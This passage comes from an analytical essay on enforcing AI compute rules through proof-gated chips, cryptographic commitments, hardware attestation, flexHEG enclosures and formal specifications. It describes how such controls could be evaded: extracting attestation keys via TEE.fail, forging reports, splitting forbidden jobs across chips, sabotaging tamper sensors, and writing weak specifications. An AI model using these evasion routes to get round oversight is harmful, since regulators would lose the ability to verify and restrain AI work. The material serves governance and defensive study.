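Exchanging messages for every proof is inconvenient, so most systems use a shortcut that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir published in 1986. The prover hashes everything it has sent so far and uses the result as the checker's random point. The prover can't simply pick a convenient point, because any change to the polynomials changes the hash.

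The shortcut fails if the programmer leaves something out of the hash, because the prover can then adjust the omitted part after learning the point. Firsov and Livshits describe a mistake of this kind that auditors found in 2023 in the verifier of Linea, a system that processes Ethereum transactions, and cite a survey of more than 140 bugs in systems of this type. The four deployed verifiers they compare have between 948 and 1,835 lines of code, about the size of a proof assistant's kernel, and like those kernels they can contain a fatal mistake.

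Even a correct implementation can be insecure. The security proof for the shortcut treats the hash function as if it gave completely random answers, but a real hash function is a program that anyone can run. Cryptographers already knew of protocols in which this difference let a prover cheat, but Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) explain in *How to Prove False Statements* that all of those protocols were contrived. They show that the shortcut can also fail for GKR, a standard and widely studied protocol. Roughly, the computation being proved can contain the hash function itself and so compute the point that is supposed to be unpredictable.

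*New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, describes the result as exciting in theory but unlikely to lead to practical attacks, because it still works only in highly contrived situations. That is less reassuring in the chip's case, because the lab writes the program and can make it as contrived as it likes. It would probably be safer for the chip to accept succinct proofs only about a program that the chip's designers had fixed in advance.

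### How firm the hard problems are

The calculation of x above proves that changing a Pedersen commitment is as hard as finding a discrete logarithm, but not that finding one is hard. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes everyday cryptographic protocols as built on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and these functions as built on hard mathematical problems. Commitments that rely on an attacker's limited computing power are possible if and only if one-way functions exist, and nobody has proved that they do.

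A proof that there are commitments whose second openings exist but are infeasible to find would also prove that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Anyone can quickly check a second opening, so if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find one whenever it exists.

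Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, according to *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. He believes that P ≠ NP and doesn't expect to see a proof. He adds that P might equal NP only through an algorithm too slow to use, or P might differ from NP while the problems people care about are still easy. So even with an answer, the chip's designers might not know whether their commitments are safe.

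In practice, cryptographers trust that a problem is hard because many capable people have tried and failed to solve it. AI is changing how strong that evidence is.

### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was a candidate for a US standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, took 60 hours to find a hidden symmetry in the scheme's underlying lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of steps needed to find the secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, puts the security of a larger version at no more than 108 bits, below its target of 128. According to Birch (2026), in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, HAWK's designers confirmed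 the attack and withdrew the scheme.

The attack doesn't affect either commitment above, because neither uses HAWK's lattice. It would matter if the chip used HAWK signatures to recognise new rules. The attack still takes exponential time, but that is only mildly reassuring. If someone halved the exponent for finding collisions in a 256-bit hash function, from 128 to 64, the time the Bitcoin network would need to find one would fall from 10 billion years to a fiftieth of a second.

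Attacks on hash functions have improved less dramatically. Anthropic reports gains of less than tenfold against SHA-1, an old hash function with known collisions, and Poseidon, which many succinct proof systems use. A tenfold gain would shorten a 10-billion-year attack to one billion years. Aumasson expects this kind of cryptography to hold. He thinks the fact that Mythos found no attack on the full version of AES, the most widely used cipher, may be more significant than its improvement to an attack on a weakened version.

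HAWK had security proofs too. The slides *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) give a history of the scheme in which those proofs became more rigorous while the hard problem they relied on became less clean. A more rigorous proof that breaking a scheme means solving a certain problem gives little assurance if the problem turns out to be easy.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves three variables. ETH states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2ᶜⁿ steps. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new algorithm's running time as

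2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O allows for a constant multiple. This is subexponential, because the exponent grows more slowly than n, but only slightly more slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, the exponent is n for 65,536 variables and still 0.75n for 2⁶⁴ variables. A polynomial algorithm that took n³ steps would solve a problem with 10,000 variables in a trillion steps.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the solvers people already use.

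It would be a poor way to attack a hash commitment even if it worked at ordinary sizes, because translating a hash function such as SHA-256 into 3-SAT adds tens of thousands of variables for the intermediate steps. With 50,000 variables and an exponent only a tenth of that number, the attack would take 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ steps, whereas guessing 256 random bits takes at most 2²⁵⁶ tries. Fortnow notes that translating other NP problems into 3-SAT also adds too many variables.

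The refutation removed a possible reason for believing in commitments. Quantum Zeitgeist describes a paper that worked towards deriving one-way functions from ETH. If that had succeeded, commitments would have rested on a much-studied hypothesis about 3-SAT. That derivation would now start from a false premise, but one-way functions may still exist. Ordinary hash and Pedersen commitments never relied on ETH. Subexponential algorithms for discrete logarithms in modular arithmetic have existed for decades, which is why engineers use moduli of thousands of bits.

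### Results since October

On November 30 Anthropic published a quantum attack on problems behind some of the new standards meant to resist quantum computers. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, which is much closer to polynomial than the 3-SAT algorithm's. But the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) calls its scale "galactic", and Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even at the lowest security level. The attack gives ordinary computers no advantage. It affects commitments built from the same structured lattices, because larger keys add less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had thought. It does not affect hash commitments.

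Two days later, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some current cryptography, though Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that unreleased models at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

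CircleID's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Cryptographic Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* notes that the two companies haven't named the affected algorithms. RSA and elliptic curves are the obvious candidates because they are the main systems that the post-quantum standards replace. Most modern Pedersen commitments and many succinct proofs use elliptic curves. If the weakness lets people compute discrete logarithms on those curves, a sender could open a Pedersen commitment to a different value, though the values in old commitments would stay secret.

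Hash commitments look safer. ML-DSA, one of the unaffected standards, hashes each message with a function from the SHA-3 family before signing it. Anyone who could find collisions in that function could transfer a signature from one message to another, so a serious weakness there would have affected the standard. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* points out that nobody knows whether secure public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over the internet, is possible. Even if it isn't, hash commitments could still be secure, because commitments need only one-way functions, which might still exist.

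### A broken assumption and a corrupt guardian

The symmetry that weakens HAWK existed before anyone designed the scheme. Nobody chose it, and no bribe could have added or removed it. The stakes affect a corrupt inspector's price and how much effort people put into solving a mathematical problem, but not how difficult the problem is.

A broken assumption can do more damage than a bribed inspector who lets one factory pollute, because an easy way to find collisions would affect every chip that used the same hash function. But a published attack is easier to deal with than an accusation of bribery. HAWK's designers could check the mathematics themselves, and nobody had to decide whether an accuser was lying to collect a reward.

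The difference is smaller while an attack remains secret. Someone who can change commitments may use that ability, sell it or report it, and a sender who opens a commitment only once, to a false value, leaves no visible sign of fraud. In early December, two AI labs announced that they had been keeping encryption breakthroughs secret. A week earlier, on November 28, Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, had offered a reason to suspect that labs weren't doing this. The two labs had told the US government, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they won't publish their methods. That may well be the responsible choice, but for now everyone else has to rely on the labs and the government not to exploit the weaknesses. The secret may not last, because the two labs found weaknesses separately and a third could do the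 same.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A sender could publish both a hash commitment and a Pedersen commitment to the same value. Changing the value would then require breaking both, although it would be revealed if either one failed to hide it. The group also recommends making broken schemes quick to replace. For the chip, this means somebody must be able to change the cryptography that protects its rules, and whoever can do that may also be able to change the rules.

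## Hardware roots of trust and the people behind them

Proofs and commitments protect the proof-gated chip only if the physical chip does the calculations its designers intended. The chip sits in the lab's building, and a regulator elsewhere sees only the messages it sends. A lab that wanted to break the rules could run its jobs on an ordinary chip and send messages that seemed to come from the gated one.

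A hardware root of trust is a part of the chip, usually holding a secret key, on which every later check of that machine depends. Nvidia's current AI chips have one, according to Red Hat (2026). The root of trust is the first link in a chain of checks that runs from the factory to the regulator's computer, and different people could break the chain at each link.

### From the factory to the regulator

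The manufacturer first puts a secret key into the chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and describes keys that Nvidia fuses into its H100 chip at manufacture. Anyone at the factory who copied such a key could impersonate the chip. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that vendors know either the key that signs a processor's statements or the secret from which the processor derives that key, so a vendor may not even need to copy it.

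When the chip starts up, secure boot lets it run its firmware, the low-level code that runs before anything else, only if the firmware has a valid signature from the vendor. Many chips also reject any version numbered below a stored minimum, so that the lab can't reinstall a signed version with a known bug. Anyone who holds the vendor's signing key or finds a mistake in the check can get bad firmware past it. Flaws that an administrator can exploit matter here because the proof-gated chip's administrator would work for the lab. AMD, which makes processors for data centres, disclosed that a faulty signature check could let an administrator load malicious microcode, the code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. In May, AMD (2026) published fixes for further flaws, including one that might have let an administrator run code on the processor's security unit.

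The chip then measures its software, which means hashing each piece before running it. A register inside the chip starts at zero, and each piece updates it by the rule

new value = H(old value, H(piece))

where H is a hash function. The final value depends on every piece and on their order, so changing one character of the proof checker would change the result. The weak point is software that the chip doesn't measure. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives an example from Google's cloud. Configuration tables from the host computer can carry code that runs inside a customer's protected machine, and Google publishes no signed values against which the customer could check them. The proof-gated chip would have to measure its rules as well as its checker.

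When the regulator asks for an attestation, the chip signs the register's value together with a random number the regulator has just chosen, so the lab can't reuse an old answer. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) tested this on a software imitation of a security chip. The verifying program accepted a good report and caught three bad ones: a report from a machine with a different AI model, an old report sent a second time, and a valid report attached to a forged record of what the AI had done. But someone who extracted the signing key could forge any report.

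Finally, the regulator checks the signature against a certificate in which the vendor vouches that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The regulator also compares the register with the value that approved software would give. A dishonest vendor could issue a certificate for a chip that doesn't exist. If the regulator leaves the comparison to a verification service, whoever runs the service could lie about the result.

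*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a NIST draft, describes a service that releases the key to an encrypted AI model only after the requesting machine passes attestation. But *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, warns that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not whether the code is correct.

### Moving the trust to the vendor

Sokolov compares attestation to an aircraft's flight recorder. The crew neither builds nor opens the recorder, so investigators can rely on it more than on a logbook the crew wrote. But Sokolov concedes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The regulator no longer has to trust the lab, but must trust the vendor's certificates, the people who protect the keys, the supply chain and the verifier.

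The move is often worthwhile because it takes trust away from the party with the most to gain from cheating. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes how secure enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it and from the customer whose data it processes. A bank that rents computers from Microsoft can rely on Intel to keep Microsoft from seeing the bank's data, and Intel has little reason to help Microsoft spy on a bank.

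It is less clear that a vendor would resist a large AI lab, which may be one of its best customers. A vendor's signing key could cover every chip of a given model, so a single bribe could compromise them all. A government might also demand the keys. In the United States, national security letters demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that more than 11,000 were issued in 2023, and speculates that such a letter could force Intel or AMD to hand over the keys of particular processors. Whether or not that has happened, a rival state would have good reason to doubt an attestation that rests on an American company's word.

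### TEE.fail

The lab may not need the vendor's help if it can get the key out of the chip. Attestation usually comes as part of a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor meant to keep even the machine's owner from reading or changing what runs there. In October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on TEEs that requires physical access to the machine. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hobbyist could carry it out with equipment costing less than $1,000. An earlier estimate for this kind of attack was about $170,000.

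They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", which marks a machine as fully trusted. With such a key, they could sign a report that software was running under protection when it wasn't. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, although these were not the processor's own attestation keys. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running AI jobs with no protection. Nvidia's protection works only together with that of an Intel or AMD processor, as *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains, so breaking the processor's attestation was enough.

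In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such attacks are out of scope, meaning that its products were never supposed to withstand them. AMD takes the same view in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no plans for a fix. AMD does sometimes fix flaws outside its threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes, dated December 2025, for another flaw that required physical access to exploit. But according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can repair the relevant hardware in its existing processors.

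*AMD SEV-SNP* argues that these attacks confirm that the vendors were right to exclude physical access. This is a reasonable answer for the bank, because Microsoft guards its buildings and would lose a lot of business if customers caught it attacking its own machines. It doesn't help with the proof-gated chip, because the lab that the chip is supposed to restrain has physical access to it.

A lab with a stolen attestation key couldn't use it to open the chip's gate, which blocks any job without a proof, regardless of what the regulator believes. But the lab could run forbidden jobs on ordinary chips and use the key to sign reports saying they ran on the gated chip. The regulator might become suspicious if one chip seemed to be doing the work of a thousand.

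### Who holds the machine

Since nobody can repair the processors already in use, most responses try to establish who has physical control of them. Rezabek (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, pointed out that attestation shows what code is running but not where, and proposed combining it with evidence from a second security chip in the same machine. Ritual's engineer gives Google's firmware as an example. Anyone can download it and run it on a suitable machine in a basement, and the resulting attestation would look just like one from a Google data centre.

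Sakurai published a simpler scheme in September 2026. The organisation that runs a data centre reads a unique identity number from each of its processors and signs a certificate for that number. A remote user completes the usual attestation, then checks that the processor's number matches one of these certificates. A key stolen from a processor outside the data centre fails this check, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to a number the organisation hasn't certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud companies.

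These schemes again depend on people. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's machines, so the guarantee depends on its locks, guards and staff. They would have to stop even a short visit, because TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The same review looked at blockchain networks, some of which had used TEEs to let anyone join without permission. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or started to.

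If the lab owns the data centre, a certificate from its operator is worthless, because the lab would be vouching for itself. The regulator could insist that gated chips stay in a building that someone else runs, but it would then have to trust that operator without any further check.

### The flexHEG device

Another approach is to build hardware for untrusted owners. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), written for ARIA, a British research funding agency, describes such a design, called flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor, which monitors the AI chip and checks that its jobs obey the rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering.

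In the strongest version of flexHEG, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor's part of the device to reach the AI chip, so the processor can block a job even if the AI chip's own circuits are untrustworthy. The proof-gated chip's proof checker and stored rules would fit naturally there, although flexHEG could also enforce rules without formal proofs. An agreed group of parties would have to approve any change to the rules.

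The design also addresses a trick that a single gated chip would miss. A lab might spread one large job over many chips so that each chip stays under its limit. The guarantee processors would encrypt the traffic between chips and control the keys, so they could tell which chips were working together and add up their operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 billion bytes a second with its neighbours and perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so the share of computing power needed is

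(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%

The lab's two jobs of 1,000 proteins would still look unrelated, because they never exchange data.

The guarantee processor's design would be public. The processor can be much smaller than an AI chip and needn't contain trade secrets, so outsiders could study its design and compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. Such scans might reveal the kind of hidden capacitor that worried Tegmark and Omohundro. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that checking a scanned chip against its design still needs research.

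The enclosure is harder to check. In the companion report *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect that people could verify the logic of an existing processor, but call physical defences "much less amenable to formal verification". A proof about a circuit's logic can cover every possible input, but it can't cover every attack on the enclosure because nobody can list all the tools an attacker might use.

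Heat makes the enclosure harder to secure. An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure must let heat out, and may also have to let air or liquid through, without letting a probe in.

Makers of enclosures also tend to keep their methods secret. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices on sale with the highest rating under the main American standard for such hardware, and little public information about how they resist tampering. Nobody has publicly broken these four, although somebody broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat today's best enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

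An enclosure whose maker relies on secrecy gets much less scrutiny than a published proof checker, which weakens the earlier argument that rivals would expose a corrupt designer. Its physical flaws are also harder to fix, since a software update can't strengthen a wall.

### Erasing the keys

Some enclosures are only tamper-evident. Like a seal on a container of nuclear material, they show that somebody has been inside, which may be enough if inspectors visit regularly. Others respond to tampering, usually by zeroisation, which means erasing the device's secret keys when its sensors detect a break-in. The sensors need a battery because the lab could otherwise unplug the device before opening it. Some designs avoid the battery by deriving the key from the enclosure's electrical properties, so that damaging the enclosure destroys the key.

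A device without its keys can't decrypt stored data or sign attestations, so a thief can't read the data and the regulator notices that the attestations have stopped. The AI chip inside may still work, though. If its firmware were encrypted, erasing the key would help, but Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the decrypted firmware once could unlock every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak it. For rules that must bind the lab in future, they suggest that the device permanently disable the AI chip, for instance with a surge of voltage.

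That gives anyone who wants to stop the lab's work a way to sabotage it, because setting off the sensors is easier than getting past them, as a cheat would have to. A rival with a few minutes in the data centre, or control of its cooling system, might be able to destroy the chips without ever being able to run a forbidden job on them.

Accidents could also destroy chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each enclosure gives a false alarm once in 1,000 years and the lab has 100,000 chips. If every chip has its own enclosure, the lab loses about 100 chips a year. If each enclosure holds 72 chips, there are only one or two false alarms a year, but each destroys 72 chips, so the average loss is the same. A saboteur would much prefer the larger enclosures, because triggering one would destroy 72 chips at once. Making the sensors less sensitive would save chips but make cheating easier.

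Erasing the keys without damaging the chip is a milder response, because somebody could inspect the chip afterwards and give it new keys. But anyone who can do that can also give keys to a chip the lab has altered, so the lab could try to bribe them.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, later proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the AI chip instead of relying on a single guarantee processor. Each block shuts down a piece of essential circuitry unless it keeps receiving authorisation. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of those on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many of the blocks, but no shared barrier protects them, and Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defences against someone who extracts secrets by measuring a chip's power use. The design also depends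 on somebody to issue the authorisations.

### Two chips that must agree

None of this would satisfy a country that distrusts the manufacturer. For that case, Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs each design and make their own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would have one processor from each bloc, and the device would lock if the two processors' outputs didn't match.

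Suppose that bloc A has secretly built its processor to approve any job containing a certain phrase.

| Job | A's processor | B's processor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the rules | Approves | Approves | Job runs |
| Breaks the rules, contains A's phrase | Approves | Rejects | Device locks |
| Obeys the rules, but A wants to stop it | Rejects | Approves | Device locks |
| Breaks the intended rules through a gap in the specification | Approves | Approves | Job runs |

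A backdoor built by one bloc is useless without the other bloc's help. In Strulovici's chain of monitors, corruption spread because neighbours could always strike a deal. Here the neighbours are rivals, and they would have to strike their deal before making the processors, then hide the evidence of it from everyone who examined them. A country outside both blocs could rely on the device without trusting either bloc, as long as it didn't expect them to collude.

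But each bloc gains the power to sabotage, as the third row shows. Petrie and Aarne mention using three processors and following the majority, so that no single maker could stop a job, but any two makers could then approve a forbidden job. Matching also doesn't address the problem in the fourth row, just as several proof checkers can all accept a misleading theorem.

A circuit also has to compare the two outputs. If the lab could reach that circuit, the lab could make it report a match every time, and neither bloc's careful work would matter. Both blocs therefore have to accept the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's, so that an attacker would have to get through both. However, if either enclosure can disable the chip, a bloc could sabotage its rival with an oversensitive sensor.

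They also consider having each bloc make the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want to build a box the other can't open. The same arrangement wouldn't work for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could build in a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

The remaining option is for the blocs to design the enclosure together and justify each choice to one another. Publishing the design may not be enough, since people have suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. A joint project would make such weaknesses harder to plant, but rivals would have to cooperate closely on the part of the device that is hardest to verify.

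Duplicating the guarantee processor is probably affordable. Aarne and Petrie imagine that it might raise the cost of the security hardware from 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip, which they think wouldn't make the proposal unworkable.

### What is available now

Ansari rates each technology by how close it is to use. "Near-term" means that it needs engineering but no fundamental research.

| Technology | Rating in April 2026 |
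|---|---|
| Attestation based on today's commercial chips | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Needs research and development |
| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research and development |
| flexHEG | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Training runs that start only when several parties sign | Speculative |

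A treaty between rivals would depend most on the technologies that are least ready. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for tamper protection around AI chips and their memory, and notes that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks. It warns that hardware security features take years to develop. Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that building the device into leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that those chips would need another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace older ones in frontier AI development. Adding a device to existing chips, for example by replacing the card that connects them to the network, would be quicker, but the device would be easier to detach.

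Perfect protection may not be necessary. Ansari argues that even a state with specialised laboratories couldn't afford to take apart, one by one, the thousands of chips a large AI project needs. A backdoor built into every chip at the factory would be a greater danger. Ansari's standard is that tampering should cost companies and criminal groups more than compliance, and should leave evidence when a state does it, as in nuclear inspections.

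By that standard, premise 4 (that nobody can cheaply alter, bypass or replace the device) is false for processors on sale today, because a hobbyist can steal an Intel attestation key for less than $1,000. A good enclosure would make the theft much more expensive. But the methods closest to use mostly reveal tampering without preventing it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes its proposals as ways to detect violations, not to enforce compliance by themselves. A broken seal deters a lab only if someone inspects it and is willing to report what they find.

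## Who decides what gets proved

Suppose an engineer's whole specification for a program that sorts a list of numbers is that its output must be in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this specification, because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. An AI could write this program in one line and attach a valid proof, and every sound checker would accept it.

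The engineer might add that every number in the input must appear in the output. That rules out the empty list, but for the input 3, 1, 2 it still allows the output 1, 2, 3, 10. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng and Sergey, 2026) uses this version as an example of a specification that looks plausible but is too weak. A good specification requires the output to be in order and to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

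Sorting is an easy case because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. The argument for ending the chain in a device depends on premise 5, that the device enforces the rule people wanted. For most rules worth enforcing, people would first have to work out what they wanted.

### A rule about pathogens

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro describe terrorists who use AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to build it and release it from drones. The paper would require a proof of safety at every stage, from the design of the virus to the drones' take-off.

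Suppose a government wants the proof-gated chip to enforce the rule "no job may help make a pathogen". The checker can't use this sentence until somebody defines its terms.

| Term | One possible definition | What follows from it | Whose judgement it encodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | Anything on an official list | A new virus is allowed until officials add it | The officials who keep the list |
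| Pathogen | Anything that can cause disease in people | Wheat rust is allowed, but a bacterium that lives harmlessly in many people's noses is not | Doctors, not farmers |
| Make | Produce the complete DNA sequence | Designing one dangerous gene is allowed | Biologists who think assembly is the hard part |
| Help | Raise the chance of success by more than 1% | Much vaccine research may be forbidden | Whoever weighs epidemics against cures |
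| Job | One program, run once | A lab can split forbidden work in two | The chip's engineers |

"Help" is the hardest of these to define. A neural network that scores proteins by how tightly they bind to human cells is useful both for designing drugs and for adapting a virus to people. If any contribution counts as help, the chip will block a lot of ordinary medical research. If only large contributions count, somebody has to choose the threshold, and so decide how much extra risk of an epidemic to accept in exchange for finding drugs faster.

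The chip's designers would probably replace "help" with a condition that can be proved, such as "no output may contain a stretch of 200 DNA letters that matches a listed genome". Whether obeying this rule would prevent any epidemics is a separate problem that depends on biology and on what people do with the output.

### Weak, mistaken and contested rules

Even the narrower rule can be weak, mistaken or contested. It is weak because its author meant everything in it but left something out, so a lab's program could comply with it and still print a forbidden genome in pieces of 199 letters.

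A mistaken rule differs from what its author meant. Suppose she meant to forbid outputs that match *any* genome on the list, but wrote *every* instead. No stretch of 200 letters matches all of them, so every job satisfies the rule and the chip blocks nothing.

A contested rule is exactly what its author wanted, but other people reject it. For example, the government might have left crop diseases off the list because it was worried about human ones, and a country that depends on wheat exports might object.

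Let I be the set of jobs that the author intends to allow, and F the set that the formal rule allows. The rule is faithful if

F = I

F is too permissive if it contains a job that is not in I, and too strict if it leaves out a job that is in I. It can be both. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines faithfulness in much the same way for ordinary programs, using pairs of inputs and outputs instead of jobs. Mathematics can help find differences between F and I if the author can recognise which jobs belong in I. When a rule is contested, two people have different sets in mind, I₁ and I₂. F can't equal both, and no theorem can establish which one it should equal.

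The lab will usually complain if a rule is so strict that the chip blocks its normal work, but it has no reason to report a rule that lets too much through.

Something similar happens in mathematics, where nobody has a motive to cheat. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three formal versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On a mountain trail, this means that some point is at least as high as every other point. One version omits the requirement that the set contain any points, which makes it false, so nobody can prove it and the error is likely to surface. Another swaps the order of "some" and "every", so that for every point on the trail, some point is at least as high. This is trivially true because each point is as high as itself. A prover will succeed with either this version or the correct one, so its success won't show which one it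 proved.

### What lean-zip's proofs covered

A specification can also be faithful as far as it goes and cover only part of a system. Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version in Lean of the popular compression library zlib, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This theorem would also hold for a program that copied files without shrinking them, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format.

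*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip in April 2026. A programmer gave the code to a Claude agent for a weekend, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up. The agent used fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see what breaks it. It found two faults in 105 million runs.

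One fault was in the part of lean-zip that opens ZIP archives. The data size recorded in a 156-byte file can be several exabytes, or billions of gigabytes. Lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory without checking the figure, and crashed. The standard unzip program first compares the recorded size with the size of the file. An attacker could use the fault to put a system out of action, which is called denial of service. Nobody had proved anything about this part of the program or written a specification for it.

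The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, but the computer's numbers wrap round to zero at 2⁶⁴. If a file asks for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the calculation is

(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 − 2⁶⁴ = 23

The runtime therefore reserves 23 bytes and then tries to read far more data into them, which overwrites other parts of memory. The lean-zip proofs relied on the runtime working correctly, so this was a fault in the trusted computing base. It affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

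The agent found no memory errors in the code that the proofs covered. That is impressive, since zlib itself has had such errors for decades. But an attacker needs only one failure anywhere in the program, and the archive reader is the first part to handle an untrusted file.

### 123 libraries that don't crash

A much larger project avoided writing a separate specification for each program. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem. Smith (2026) gives the size of the result in the title *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*.

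The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes open-source software. Developers had already written small test programs for it, each of which feeds data into part of a library, and Claude turned 239 of these tests into theorems. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorems concern whether a compiled test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that stops the program if a condition is false). The theorems cover every input under 64 megabytes, whereas fuzzing can try only some of them.

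The people who wrote the tests chose which parts of each library to cover, and Anthropic and Theorem chose what to prove about those parts. Nobody had to describe what any library was for. The work was still useful, because Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and some proofs became possible only after it had patched those bugs.

The theorems don't apply to functions that no test program calls. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a relatively simple type of processor, whereas most servers use x86. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes what may be the first published proof about a complete Linux program on x86, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

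The choice of which property to prove is a more lasting limit. An image library could turn every picture upside down without crashing and still satisfy the specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) discusses errors of this kind, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. These errors rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, a login page can accept expired passwords and otherwise run normally.

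Freedom from crashes worked as a requirement for 123 libraries because it fits all of them and hardly anyone disagrees with it. The chip's limits on operations and memory are similar. *Provably safe systems* recommends starting with requirements like these, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, before attempting "don't drive humanity extinct". The pathogen rule falls somewhere between those two examples.

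### Testing a specification

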